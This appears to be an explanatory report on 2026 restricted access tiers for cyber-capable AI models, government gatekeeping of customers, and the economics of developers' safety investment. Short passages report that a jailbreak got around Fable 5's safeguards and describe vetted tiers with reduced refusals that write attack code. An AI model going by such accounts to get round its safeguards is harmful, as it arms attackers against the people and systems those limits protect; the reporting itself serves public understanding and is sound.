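# How a restricted tier of security-grade AI affects developers' incentives and safety investment

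## What a restricted tier is and who can buy from it

A restricted tier is a set of AI models, or versions of models, that a developer sells only to governments and vetted organisations. The public tier consists of models that anyone may buy or use on ordinary terms. Restricted tiers became prominent in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic kept its strongest model off general sale and offered it to about fifty organisations that maintain important software. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in code, an ability that helps attackers as well as defenders. Within three months, the US government was helping to decide who could use such models.

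A model is security-grade if officials treat its capabilities, or its protection against theft and misuse, as a national security matter. Safeguards are technical or contractual limits on what a model will do or what a customer may use it for. An approved partner is a company outside government with permission to use a restricted model.

Restricted access comes in three forms, which differ mainly in who picks the buyers. In the first, the developer picks them alone. In the second, the developer and the government agree on a list. In the third, the government is the customer and runs a version of the model on its own classified networks.

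People disagree about whether arrangements like these serve the public. The dispute is about safety standards, transparency and competitive pressure. Developers might strengthen their security, safeguards, testing and alignment work (making a model pursue the aims its makers intend), or a powerful customer might bargain some of that away. Transparency is how much outsiders can learn about what the models do and the terms on which developers supply them. A restricted tier could slow the race between developers by delaying releases, or speed it up by giving them another prize to compete for.

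### Buyers the developer chooses

In early April 2026, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not put on general sale. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Four were large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three made chips or network equipment (Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), and two sold security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The launch partners included no government agency. They did include Google, which sells competing frontier models, so Anthropic was evidently not using the tier to keep its strongest model away from rivals.

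The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word). Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Split evenly among the first fifty or so organisations, that would be about $2 million each, enough for 16 billion output tokens. The list price may therefore hardly have mattered to many early partners, and Glasswing at this stage looked more like a subsidised defence programme than a business.

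On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partner organisations in more than fifteen countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. An attack on the code of any of them could do serious damage, and Anthropic estimated that for most, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, though the company did not specify them. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not present the restriction as permanent. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

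OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) described a programme with three levels of access, built around how often the model refuses requests. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders who passed vetting for Trusted Access for Cyber got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused least and came with stronger verification and account controls.

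In an OpenAI demonstration, a user asks for working attack code for a publicly known flaw, to check that a repair has worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers a harmless version checker instead. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the code and a practice server to try it on. When the user asks to run the attack against a live machine, the Trusted Access version declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. OpenAI said it had trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and had not meant it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Customers who pass the vetting therefore gain permission to do more, with little or no extra capability.

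The programme is now called Daybreak, and its two approved levels are Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's overview of Daybreak. Red is for businesses whose authorised work includes attacking systems to test them, and the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Red. Governments have their own application form. OpenAI's Daybreak help page lists no separate price for either level. Under the rules on that page, a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Approved customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others.

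### Buyers the government helps to choose

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic widened Glasswing. Most of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government and private networks. Section 3 bears on restricted tiers and gave officials 60 days to set up the following procedure.

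1. Officials develop a classified benchmarking process, in effect a secret set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, makes that determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
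3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. Developer and government together select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.
5. A final clause rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model.

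In the order's text, the 30-day period in the third step runs up to the release to partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explained it to Congress the same way, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and other news accounts described it as a period before public release. The government therefore gets access first, then the partners, then the public. A developer that plans to supply its partners on 31 March could give the government access from 1 March, and the public would get access some time after 31 March. The order doesn't limit how long the public may have to wait.

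It also doesn't define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service noted, or provide any new money. The details are in a framework that officials completed in August but did not publish. People who talked to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) said the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, and only those that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either phrase. The government would hold models under review in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. It remained unclear which companies qualify as trusted partners and where foreign governments stand. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still secret on 10 September, so companies that want early access have no public list of criteria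 to meet. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America.

The clause against licensing limits only what officials may create under section 3 of the order. Section 5 leaves all the agencies' other legal powers unchanged, including export control, the authority to stop sensitive goods and technology from reaching foreigners. The government used that authority ten days after the signing.

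### June and July 2026

On 12 June the US government directed Anthropic to cut off access to two new models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. One was Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic sold only to vetted partners. The other was Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public with Mythos-level capabilities and safeguards that blocked risky uses. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this was the only way to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not sort its customers by nationality overnight.

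Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process, but had not followed one here.

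The clearest published case of a partner list agreed with government came two weeks later, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved. It did not name them, and it said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

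That same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable 5 stayed unavailable, even though it was the version with safeguards. Officials may have trusted customer vetting more than safeguards that somebody had reportedly bypassed, which would explain the decision. Both restrictions were short. The government lifted the export controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails to Fable 5, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI fully released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

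The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July. Officially, it is the clearinghouse that section 2 of the executive order called for, in which several departments and private companies collect reports of software flaws, check them and get the worst ones repaired first. The White House (2026) did not mention approving anyone's customers in its Gold Eagle announcement. Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited one person familiar with the matter who said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. CNBC also reported, again citing one person, that future rollouts under Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval of the partners. A White House official denied this, saying that companies choose whether to attend meetings and submit models for testing,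 and that they alone decide when and how widely to release them.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeated the anonymous accounts as settled fact, which is more than one or two unnamed people can support. The companies themselves, however, have said that the government approved customers in June. OpenAI said so about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic said that it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after government approval. A standing approval rule remains unproven. The current pages for Daybreak and for Anthropic's verification programmes describe applications that the companies review, and mention no government step. That is some evidence against a general approval requirement, although an unpublished framework could include one that customer help pages don't mention. The safest reading is that participation is voluntary in law, but that the events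 of June 2026 may make developers reluctant to decline.

### Versions for classified networks

Models for classified government work are older than Glasswing. Anthropic introduced a set of them in June 2025 in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Only people who work in classified environments can use these models, and Anthropic published no price. It built them using feedback from government agencies, which were already running them when it made the announcement. The models handle intelligence documents and relevant foreign languages better than the ordinary versions, and they refuse less often when given classified material. Anthropic said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

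On 1 May 2026, the Department of Defense widened its choice of suppliers by announcing agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. The approval covered Impact Level 6, the department's label for networks that carry secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most sensitive systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the department did not reveal what, if anything, it was paying the companies. The list did not include Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use, although the NSA was reportedly using its Mythos model. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was about to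 move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, with October as the target.

Military versions are not always classified. The Pentagon added its own ChatGPT for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Unlike Daybreak customers, military customers can help specify the model. A defence ministry can write fewer refusals into its requirements, while a Daybreak customer has to apply for them and OpenAI decides. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites contract records, obtained by The Intercept through a lawsuit, that show the military asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

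### What was still restricted in December 2026

The models that caused the trouble in June are no longer restricted. GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 20 customers could use at the end of June, is now an ordinary OpenAI model with standard safeguards. The table lists the main commercial offerings that were still restricted in December, according to Anthropic's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* and OpenAI's help pages.

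| Restricted offering | Who can get it | What the public can get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted security teams | Claude Fable models |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with advanced cyber capabilities | Vetted security teams | The same models with standard safeguards |
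| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | General GPT-6 models |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | All Daybreak Red organisations | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Customers that already had access | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with reduced refusals | Daybreak Red organisations | The same models with standard safeguards |

Versions for classified networks come on top of these, and no public list of them exists.

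In several rows, the public can buy the same model. In April Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, but by December it was mostly restricting who could use a model with safeguards removed. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributed such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. Customers outside the tier therefore lose very little for most work, but in offensive security and some areas of biology they can be unable to use the model for a task at all.

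The starting price of Mythos 5.2 is 68% below that of Mythos Preview, at $8 for a million input tokens and $40 for a million output tokens. By default, vetted customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. A bank or a hospital may object to this more than to the price.

### The government as customer and as gatekeeper

Economists' analysis of a government that buys advanced technology starts from monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer, which can push the price down by buying less. The market for fighter aircraft comes close to this, because a manufacturer has few other buyers if its own defence ministry declines. Procurement is the process by which a government chooses its suppliers, sets the terms and pays. Clearance is official permission to handle classified information, and a company that holds it is a cleared contractor. Clearance takes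 time and money to get, which limits how many firms can compete.

The restricted tiers of 2026 fit this picture only in part. The classified versions fit it best, because a few agencies buy from a short list of approved sellers. Glasswing and Daybreak fit it poorly, because most of the known customers are private companies and the developer can turn any of them away. The partner lists of June don't really fit. When the administration approved some 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, its influence over the release came from deciding who else could buy. This gatekeeper power can far exceed the power that comes from a buyer's own spending. The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June involved no purchase, but it left Anthropic with no customers for two of its models for two weeks or more.

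## Measuring the power of the restricted buyers

The US government accounts for far less than 1% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, according to public figures. Its power to approve other customers can affect far more revenue, so any assessment of a restricted tier should measure government purchases and approvals separately.

### How a single buyer lowers the price

The economist Joan Robinson brought the word monopsony, meaning a market with a single buyer, into economics in 1933. In the standard model, the buyer pays the same price for every unit, and suppliers offer more only if the price goes up. To get one more unit, the buyer has to pay a higher price for all the units it was already buying, so its total spending rises by more than the price of the extra unit.

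Write p for the price at which suppliers will offer q units. The buyer's total outlay is p × q, and a small increase in q adds p + q(dp/dq) to it. The elasticity of supply, e, is the percentage by which suppliers increase their output if the price rises by 1%, or (dq/dp)(p/q). Substituting it in gives:

marginal outlay = p(1 + 1/e)

The buyer stops buying when the added cost of one more unit, p(1 + 1/e), equals v, the value of that unit to the buyer. It therefore pays p = v/(1 + 1/e), which is less than v. Competing buyers, each too small to move the price, would bid the price up to v.

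Suppose each unit is worth 100 to the buyer and supply follows p = 20 + 2q. Competing buyers push the price to 100, and suppliers sell 40 units. A single buyer spends 20q + 2q² in total, so its marginal outlay is 20 + 4q. This reaches 100 at 20 units, so the buyer stops there and pays 60 for each. The twentieth unit raises the total bill from 1,102 to 1,200, so it costs 98 and is worth buying. The twenty-first would raise the bill to 1,302, adding 102 for a unit worth 100.

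Suppliers' earnings above their costs fall by 1,200, from 1,600 to 400. The buyer gains 800 of that, and the other 400 is lost because suppliers don't make 20 units that would have been worth more than they cost. A ministry with this sort of power would get its models at a low price, but it would get too few of them.

### Why a small share gives little power over price

Few buyers have a market to themselves. If one of several customers cuts its purchases, the price dips and the others buy more, which props the price up again. For a buyer with a share s of all purchases, the elasticity that matters is:

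e = (a + (1 − s)b) / s

Here a is the elasticity of total supply, and b is the percentage by which the other customers cut their purchases if the price rises by 1%.

The example developer, a hypothetical firm, has yearly revenue of $50 billion, of which $2 billion, or 4%, comes from the government. If we treat that 4% as the government's share of the market and set a and b to 1, e is 49, and the government can push the price only 2% below what the product is worth to it.

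Defence contractors depend far more on the government. Lockheed Martin, the largest American one, said in its annual report for 2024 that the US government accounted for 73% of its sales, foreign customers for 26% and American commercial customers for 1%. With s at 73%, the same formula gives a price about 37% below value. The elasticities are only illustrative, but the gap between 2% and 37% comes almost entirely from the buyer's share.

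The model also requires a rising supply curve, and AI seems to have one in the short run. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing power under short-term commitments, which the company said cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Serving more customers at short notice was therefore expensive. A buyer big enough to change total demand could have saved money by limiting its purchases, but the government was far smaller than that.

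### What the US government pays

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, the most the government may spend under the contract. OpenAI had signed a month before the others, and the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, just under $2 million to it at the time of the award (Breaking Defense, 2025). The rest depended on officials exercising options.

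They don't seem to have exercised many under that agreement. On 31 March 2026, more than nine months after the award, the contract database HigherGov showed $2.0 million obligated to OpenAI, or 1% of the ceiling. An amendment had extended the agreement by a year and raised its recorded maximum by one dollar. The database's entry for Anthropic's agreement, last updated in August 2025, also shows about $2 million. Both entries list a "potential award" of about $2 million too, so two analysts could report values for the same contract that differ by a factor of 100 if one used that figure and the other used the ceiling.

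The government also spends money on these developers' AI outside these agreements. US Cyber Command awarded OpenAI a separate contract for training on an AI platform in October 2025. HigherGov lists its full $3.5 million as obligated, which is more than had been committed to OpenAI under its $200 million deal. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers that include one for OpenAI's work on classified networks. Agencies also buy through resellers and cloud companies, and those purchases may appear under the intermediary's name. Anthropic's own estimate was much higher than $2 million. It put existing and expected Defense Department contracts at more than $150 million a year, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. The actual figure for 2026 is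 probably between the two, since the larger one includes contracts that Anthropic had not yet won.

A broader set of contracts shows the same gap between headline value and money committed. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, almost all of it at the Defense Department, but agencies had obligated only $7.2 billion. Much of that presumably went to consultants and software integrators such as Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir rather than to the companies that train models.

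Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, got ChatGPT for $1 per agency and Claude for $1 for all three branches of government. Google followed at $0.47 per agency and xAI at $0.42. Denford and colleagues count 441 federal agencies, so OpenAI would have collected $441 if all of them had signed up for ChatGPT.

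Real prices have now replaced some of those offers. Since October 2026, agencies have paid for ChatGPT by the token at a 50% discount, under a 27-month agreement with no minimum order, according to GSA. GSA's current price list shows a 40% discount on tokens for Claude until January 2029, while Gemini and Grok still cost less than a dollar per agency until early 2027. Most of these products are not restricted, but their terms are the best public evidence of what the government can get from a developer by bargaining.

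### What the developers earn

Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October 2026, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. An amendment a week later reported just under $17.0 billion for the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to one unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two companies have counted revenue differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

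At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns the $200 million ceiling in a little over a day, and the $2 million that the Pentagon actually obligated in about a quarter of an hour. Even the $7.2 billion that agencies committed to AI contracts of every kind over two and a half years is about a quarter of what the two developers earned in three months.

The government's importance as a customer has also been shrinking. In the third quarter of 2025, a $200 million contract paid out over one year would have been worth nearly 4% of Anthropic's sales. A year later it would have been worth 0.3%, because sales had grown twelvefold. Fortune (2026) argued in February that losing the Pentagon contract was not a huge blow to a company on course for at least $18 billion of revenue that year. Anthropic passed that total well before the end of September.

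No private buyer seems to dominate either. Anthropic has about 250 customers that each spend more than $10 million a year. According to the research firm Sacra, the 11,900 or so that spend at least $100,000 bring in 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Few approved partners could worry Anthropic much by threatening to leave Glasswing. Google might, but mostly as a supplier, since Anthropic has committed to spending about $121 billion on its cloud services.

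The government could become a much bigger customer. Fortune put total federal technology spending at about $140 billion a year, and AI is still a fraction of that. If a tenth of the total were split equally among four frontier developers, each would get $3.5 billion a year, or 7% of the example developer's present revenue. That would make the government a very good customer, but it would still provide a far smaller share of the developer's revenue than of Lockheed Martin's.

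### Are the discounts a sign of monopsony?

A 50% discount is far more than the 2% that the formula gives a buyer with a 4% share. But the formula assumes that everybody pays the same price, and AI developers charge different customers different prices. Large companies get discounts too. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Nobody can tell how much of the 50% is specific to the government without knowing what a bank of similar size pays.

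The quantities are also evidence against monopsony. A monopsonist gets its low price by buying less, but the agency deals spread AI widely. GSA says the deals opened access to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. OpenAI says more than a million government employees already have ChatGPT, and that its expanded agreement makes about 23 million public-sector workers eligible.

A simpler explanation is that developers were offering cheap trials. GSA said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. Once employees rely on a tool, the seller can charge for it, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. FedScoop reported in the summer of 2026 that three of the cheap deals were about to expire with no public plan for replacing them, which puts the government in an awkward position as a buyer. Developers may also have wanted the goodwill of a government that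 can delay their releases, though that would be hard to prove from prices alone.

### When few sellers face one buyer

The monopsony model assumes many suppliers that take whatever price the buyer sets. But only a handful of companies can supply a frontier model for classified networks, and each can refuse. In the extreme case of one buyer and one seller, called a bilateral monopoly, the two sides have to bargain, and the price depends on what each would do without a deal.

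In the earlier example, a single seller with the same costs would spend 2,400 to make 40 units, which are worth 4,000 to the buyer. Both sides can gain by trading all 40 units and bargaining over how to split the 1,600 difference. Any price between 60 and 100 per unit leaves both better off than no deal. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in which two equally placed bargainers split the gain evenly, which here means a price of 80 per unit.

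Now give one side an alternative worth 1,000. It will not accept less than that, so only the other 600 is left to split.

| Situation | Units traded | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Many buyers, many sellers | 40 | 100 |
| One buyer, many sellers | 20 | 60 |
| One buyer, one seller, no alternatives | 40 | 80 |
| The same, but the seller could earn 1,000 elsewhere | 40 | 92.50 |
| The same, but the buyer could gain 1,000 elsewhere | 40 | 67.50 |

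The buyer in a bilateral monopoly gets a better price by finding another seller, or by persuading the current one that it could. It has no reason to cut its purchases. The Pentagon has been adding sellers. It approved eight companies for its classified networks in May 2026, and ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on its unclassified AI portal at the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

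Developers have strong alternatives too, because they can use the same chips and researchers to serve private customers. Lockheed Martin cannot sell its fighters to private customers. The government also cannot credibly threaten to drop a developer immediately, because switching takes time. When President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models, he allowed six months to phase them out, to prevent disruption.

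Bargaining theory fits the classified versions much better than monopsony theory does, and it suggests that the buyer and the developer have fairly equal power over price. In both theories, however, the buyer's only leverage comes from its own purchases.

### Power over other people's purchases

Gatekeeper power comes from deciding who else can buy. If the example developer's top model brings in $20 billion a year and every customer for it needs government approval, the government controls 40% of the developer's sales while still paying for only 4%. To control that share through purchases alone, it would have to spend ten times as much.

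The 40% is an upper limit on what the developer could lose, because some customers would settle for an older model. If the government withholds approval for three months, up to $5 billion of sales stop. If customers accounting for three quarters of that money switch to the developer's other models and spend the same amount, the developer loses $1.25 billion. That is still two and a half times the $500 million it would lose if the government stopped all its own purchases for three months, and withholding approval takes nothing out of the government's budget.

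A developer also has to estimate how likely the block is. At a one-in-ten chance, the expected loss in this example would be only $125 million, and the developer might care more about keeping its government contracts. The threat of a block outweighs a certain loss of those contracts only if the developer thinks the block is at least 40% likely. The June episode, though brief, probably raised developers' estimates. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that month that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

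The power has limits. Without a licensing law, a block has to rest on other authority, such as export control. Blocking a security model also takes it away from the hospitals and power companies that would use it for defence. As Linthicum also warned, foreign customers who get tired of interruptions may turn to Chinese models. That would defeat much of the purpose of a block.

Officials can also affect a developer's sales through customers that themselves depend on government business. The design company Figma, which sells federal agencies AI features built on Claude, told investors that a continued ban on Anthropic might harm those sales (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026). Anthropic similarly warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to ask for extra contractual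 protection (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). If companies like Figma brought the example developer another $6 billion a year, the government could put pressure on 16% of its revenue without any approval rule.

### What would show that the power is growing

Contract ceilings are a poor guide to the buyers' power. A developer could infer very little about next year's income from a new $1 billion ceiling, which would not even guarantee a minimum, because officials can let the options lapse. Savings figures are a poor guide too. GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, which is presumably money that agencies would have spent at normal prices and that developers never received.

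Better evidence of growing power would include:

- **Payments as a share of revenue.** These should include purchases through resellers and cloud companies. Growth rates alone can mislead: Anthropic's annual pace of public-sector sales quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, by its own account, but from a base that was small next to its total sales.
- **Prices compared with those of similar private customers.** A widening gap would suggest stronger bargaining power, especially if the government were also holding back its purchases.
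- **Staff and equipment that only government work can use.** A developer with thousands of cleared employees and its own classified data centres would find it much harder to walk away.
- **Revenue from models whose customers need approval.** This is the 40% in the example. No developer publishes it, and for most models in December 2026 it may well be close to zero.
- **Approval times and refusals.** Developers could record when a model was ready, when officials approved its customers and which customers they turned down.

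Investors will get some of this information automatically. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, and they treat the whole federal government as one customer. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, federal purchases would have to reach about $6.8 billion a year to trigger disclosure. But the rule covers only what the government buys, so the example developer could need official permission for 40% of its sales and have nothing to report under it.

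## Working out what a developer will spend on safety

A profit-seeking developer spends on safety until another dollar would return less than a dollar in extra revenue and avoided losses. A strong buyer can reduce that spending by taking more of the value that safety creates. The buyer can also raise it by refusing access to developers that fall short, but only for safety it can check.

### Who gains from each kind of safety

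Safety investment covers security against theft, misuse safeguards, alignment and testing, and a buyer doesn't gain equally from all four.

Security against theft stops outsiders from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A government benefits directly, because a rival state could use a stolen model. A company that buys access mostly wants the developer to protect the company's data. Protecting that data takes some of the same work, such as controlling staff access, but the company would lose little from a theft of the weights unless the thief then attacked it.

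Misuse safeguards mainly protect people who aren't the developer's customers. A bank benefits when safeguards stop criminals from using a model to attack it, but it gets that protection whether or not it is a customer. Some buyers, such as the security teams in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, want fewer safeguards.

Rules against military use are safeguards too, and developers have given some of them up. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. They didn't necessarily cut other safety work. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it runs a broader set of tests, but xAI, which also sought defence partnerships, fell from fourth to seventh overall.

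Buyers benefit from the everyday part of alignment, which makes a model follow instructions and ignore false ones planted in a web page or document. Under the heading "Safety leads to sales", Fortune linked Anthropic's alignment research to business customers' concerns. But no company would pay the full value of preventing a failure that could harm a whole country, because most of the benefit would go to others. A government has more reason to pay for that because it is responsible for the whole population.

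Testing shows where other safety work is needed, but doesn't protect anyone by itself. A buyer benefits directly from tests of the tasks it plans to use the model for. General tests for dangerous capabilities benefit everyone, so each buyer would rather someone else paid for them.

### Tsoy's model of a developer and its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies, using travel agencies with chatbots as the example. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for a safer model. In the main analysis, the provider suffers no reputational damage, and safety earns it money only through higher fees. An extension that makes the provider liable for accidents gives similar results.

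The companies move in this order:

1. The provider enters the market and decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each customer bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each customer decides how much to add in safety work of its own.
4. The customers compete by choosing how much to produce.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solved the steps in reverse.

Safety work here means collecting data and training the model on it. For each unit that a customer produces, its costs, including the costs of accidents, are:

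cost = a + b/N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect safety, N is the effective amount of safety data, and β sets how quickly the penalty shrinks as data is added. With b at 8 and β at 1, going from one unit of data to two cuts the penalty from 8 to 4, but a third unit cuts it only to 2.7. Tsoy took these diminishing returns from scaling laws, the regular patterns in how a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

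Both sides can supply the data:

N = k + n^ρ

The customer collects k units of data, and the provider collects n units, starting from a baseline of 1. The provider's data are general and fit a customer's task less well than the customer's own data, so n is raised to an exponent ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 25 units from the provider help a customer as much as 5 units of its own. But the provider's data help all the customers.

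Each customer has a target for total safety, N, and buys whatever the provider hasn't supplied. Customers buy less as the provider supplies more, so total safety stays at the target until the provider alone exceeds it.

When negotiating fees, the provider and each customer split the gain from their deal, taking everyone else's deals as given. The provider's share depends on its bargaining power. It may underinvest in safety because it pays the full cost before these negotiations and then gets only part of the gain.

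Suppose ten customers have a target of 8, ρ is 0.5, a unit of data costs 1 for everyone, and the provider charges flat fees that give it half the gain. These are illustrative numbers for Tsoy's formulas. When the provider supplies n units, one more saves each customer 0.5/√n units of its own data, or 5/√n across all ten. It is cheapest for the group if the provider keeps adding data until that saving falls to the cost of 1, at n = 25. The provider counts only its half of the saving, 2.5/√n, so it stops at n = 6.25.

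| | Provider keeps half the gain | Cheapest for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's level, n | 6.25 | 25 |
| Data the provider buys above the baseline | 5.25 | 24 |
| Data each customer buys | 5.5 | 3 |
| Total cost | 60.25 | 54 |
| Safety of each customer's product, N | 8 | 8 |

The products are equally safe in both columns. The provider's underinvestment wastes 6.25 units of money, because ten customers each do work that the provider could have done once. The customers would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains alone, and the fee negotiations don't lead to that payment.

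Customers of a restricted tier can't always make up for safety work the developer doesn't do. A bank can test its own chatbot and filter its answers, but it can't guard the developer's servers and usually can't retrain the model. If customers add no safety measures of their own, the product is less safe when the provider has less bargaining power. With ρ at 0.5 and β at 1, halving the provider's bargaining power cuts its safety data by 37% and raises the accident penalty by 26%.

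### Why competing customers invest more

A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although the other agencies lose them. Competing customers therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

Under Tsoy's formulas, with ten customers, β at 1 and fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each customer's target is twice the level that would maximise joint profits. It is only about 3% above the level that would maximise market welfare, which is those profits plus consumers' gains from the product. This measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the extra 3% doesn't show that the products are too safe.

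This competition can also make up for the provider's weak incentive. If the customers buy no safety data of their own, the provider can charge for the competitive advantage that safety gives them, and may invest more than the amount that would maximise industry profits. If they do buy their own data, the provider always invests less than that amount.

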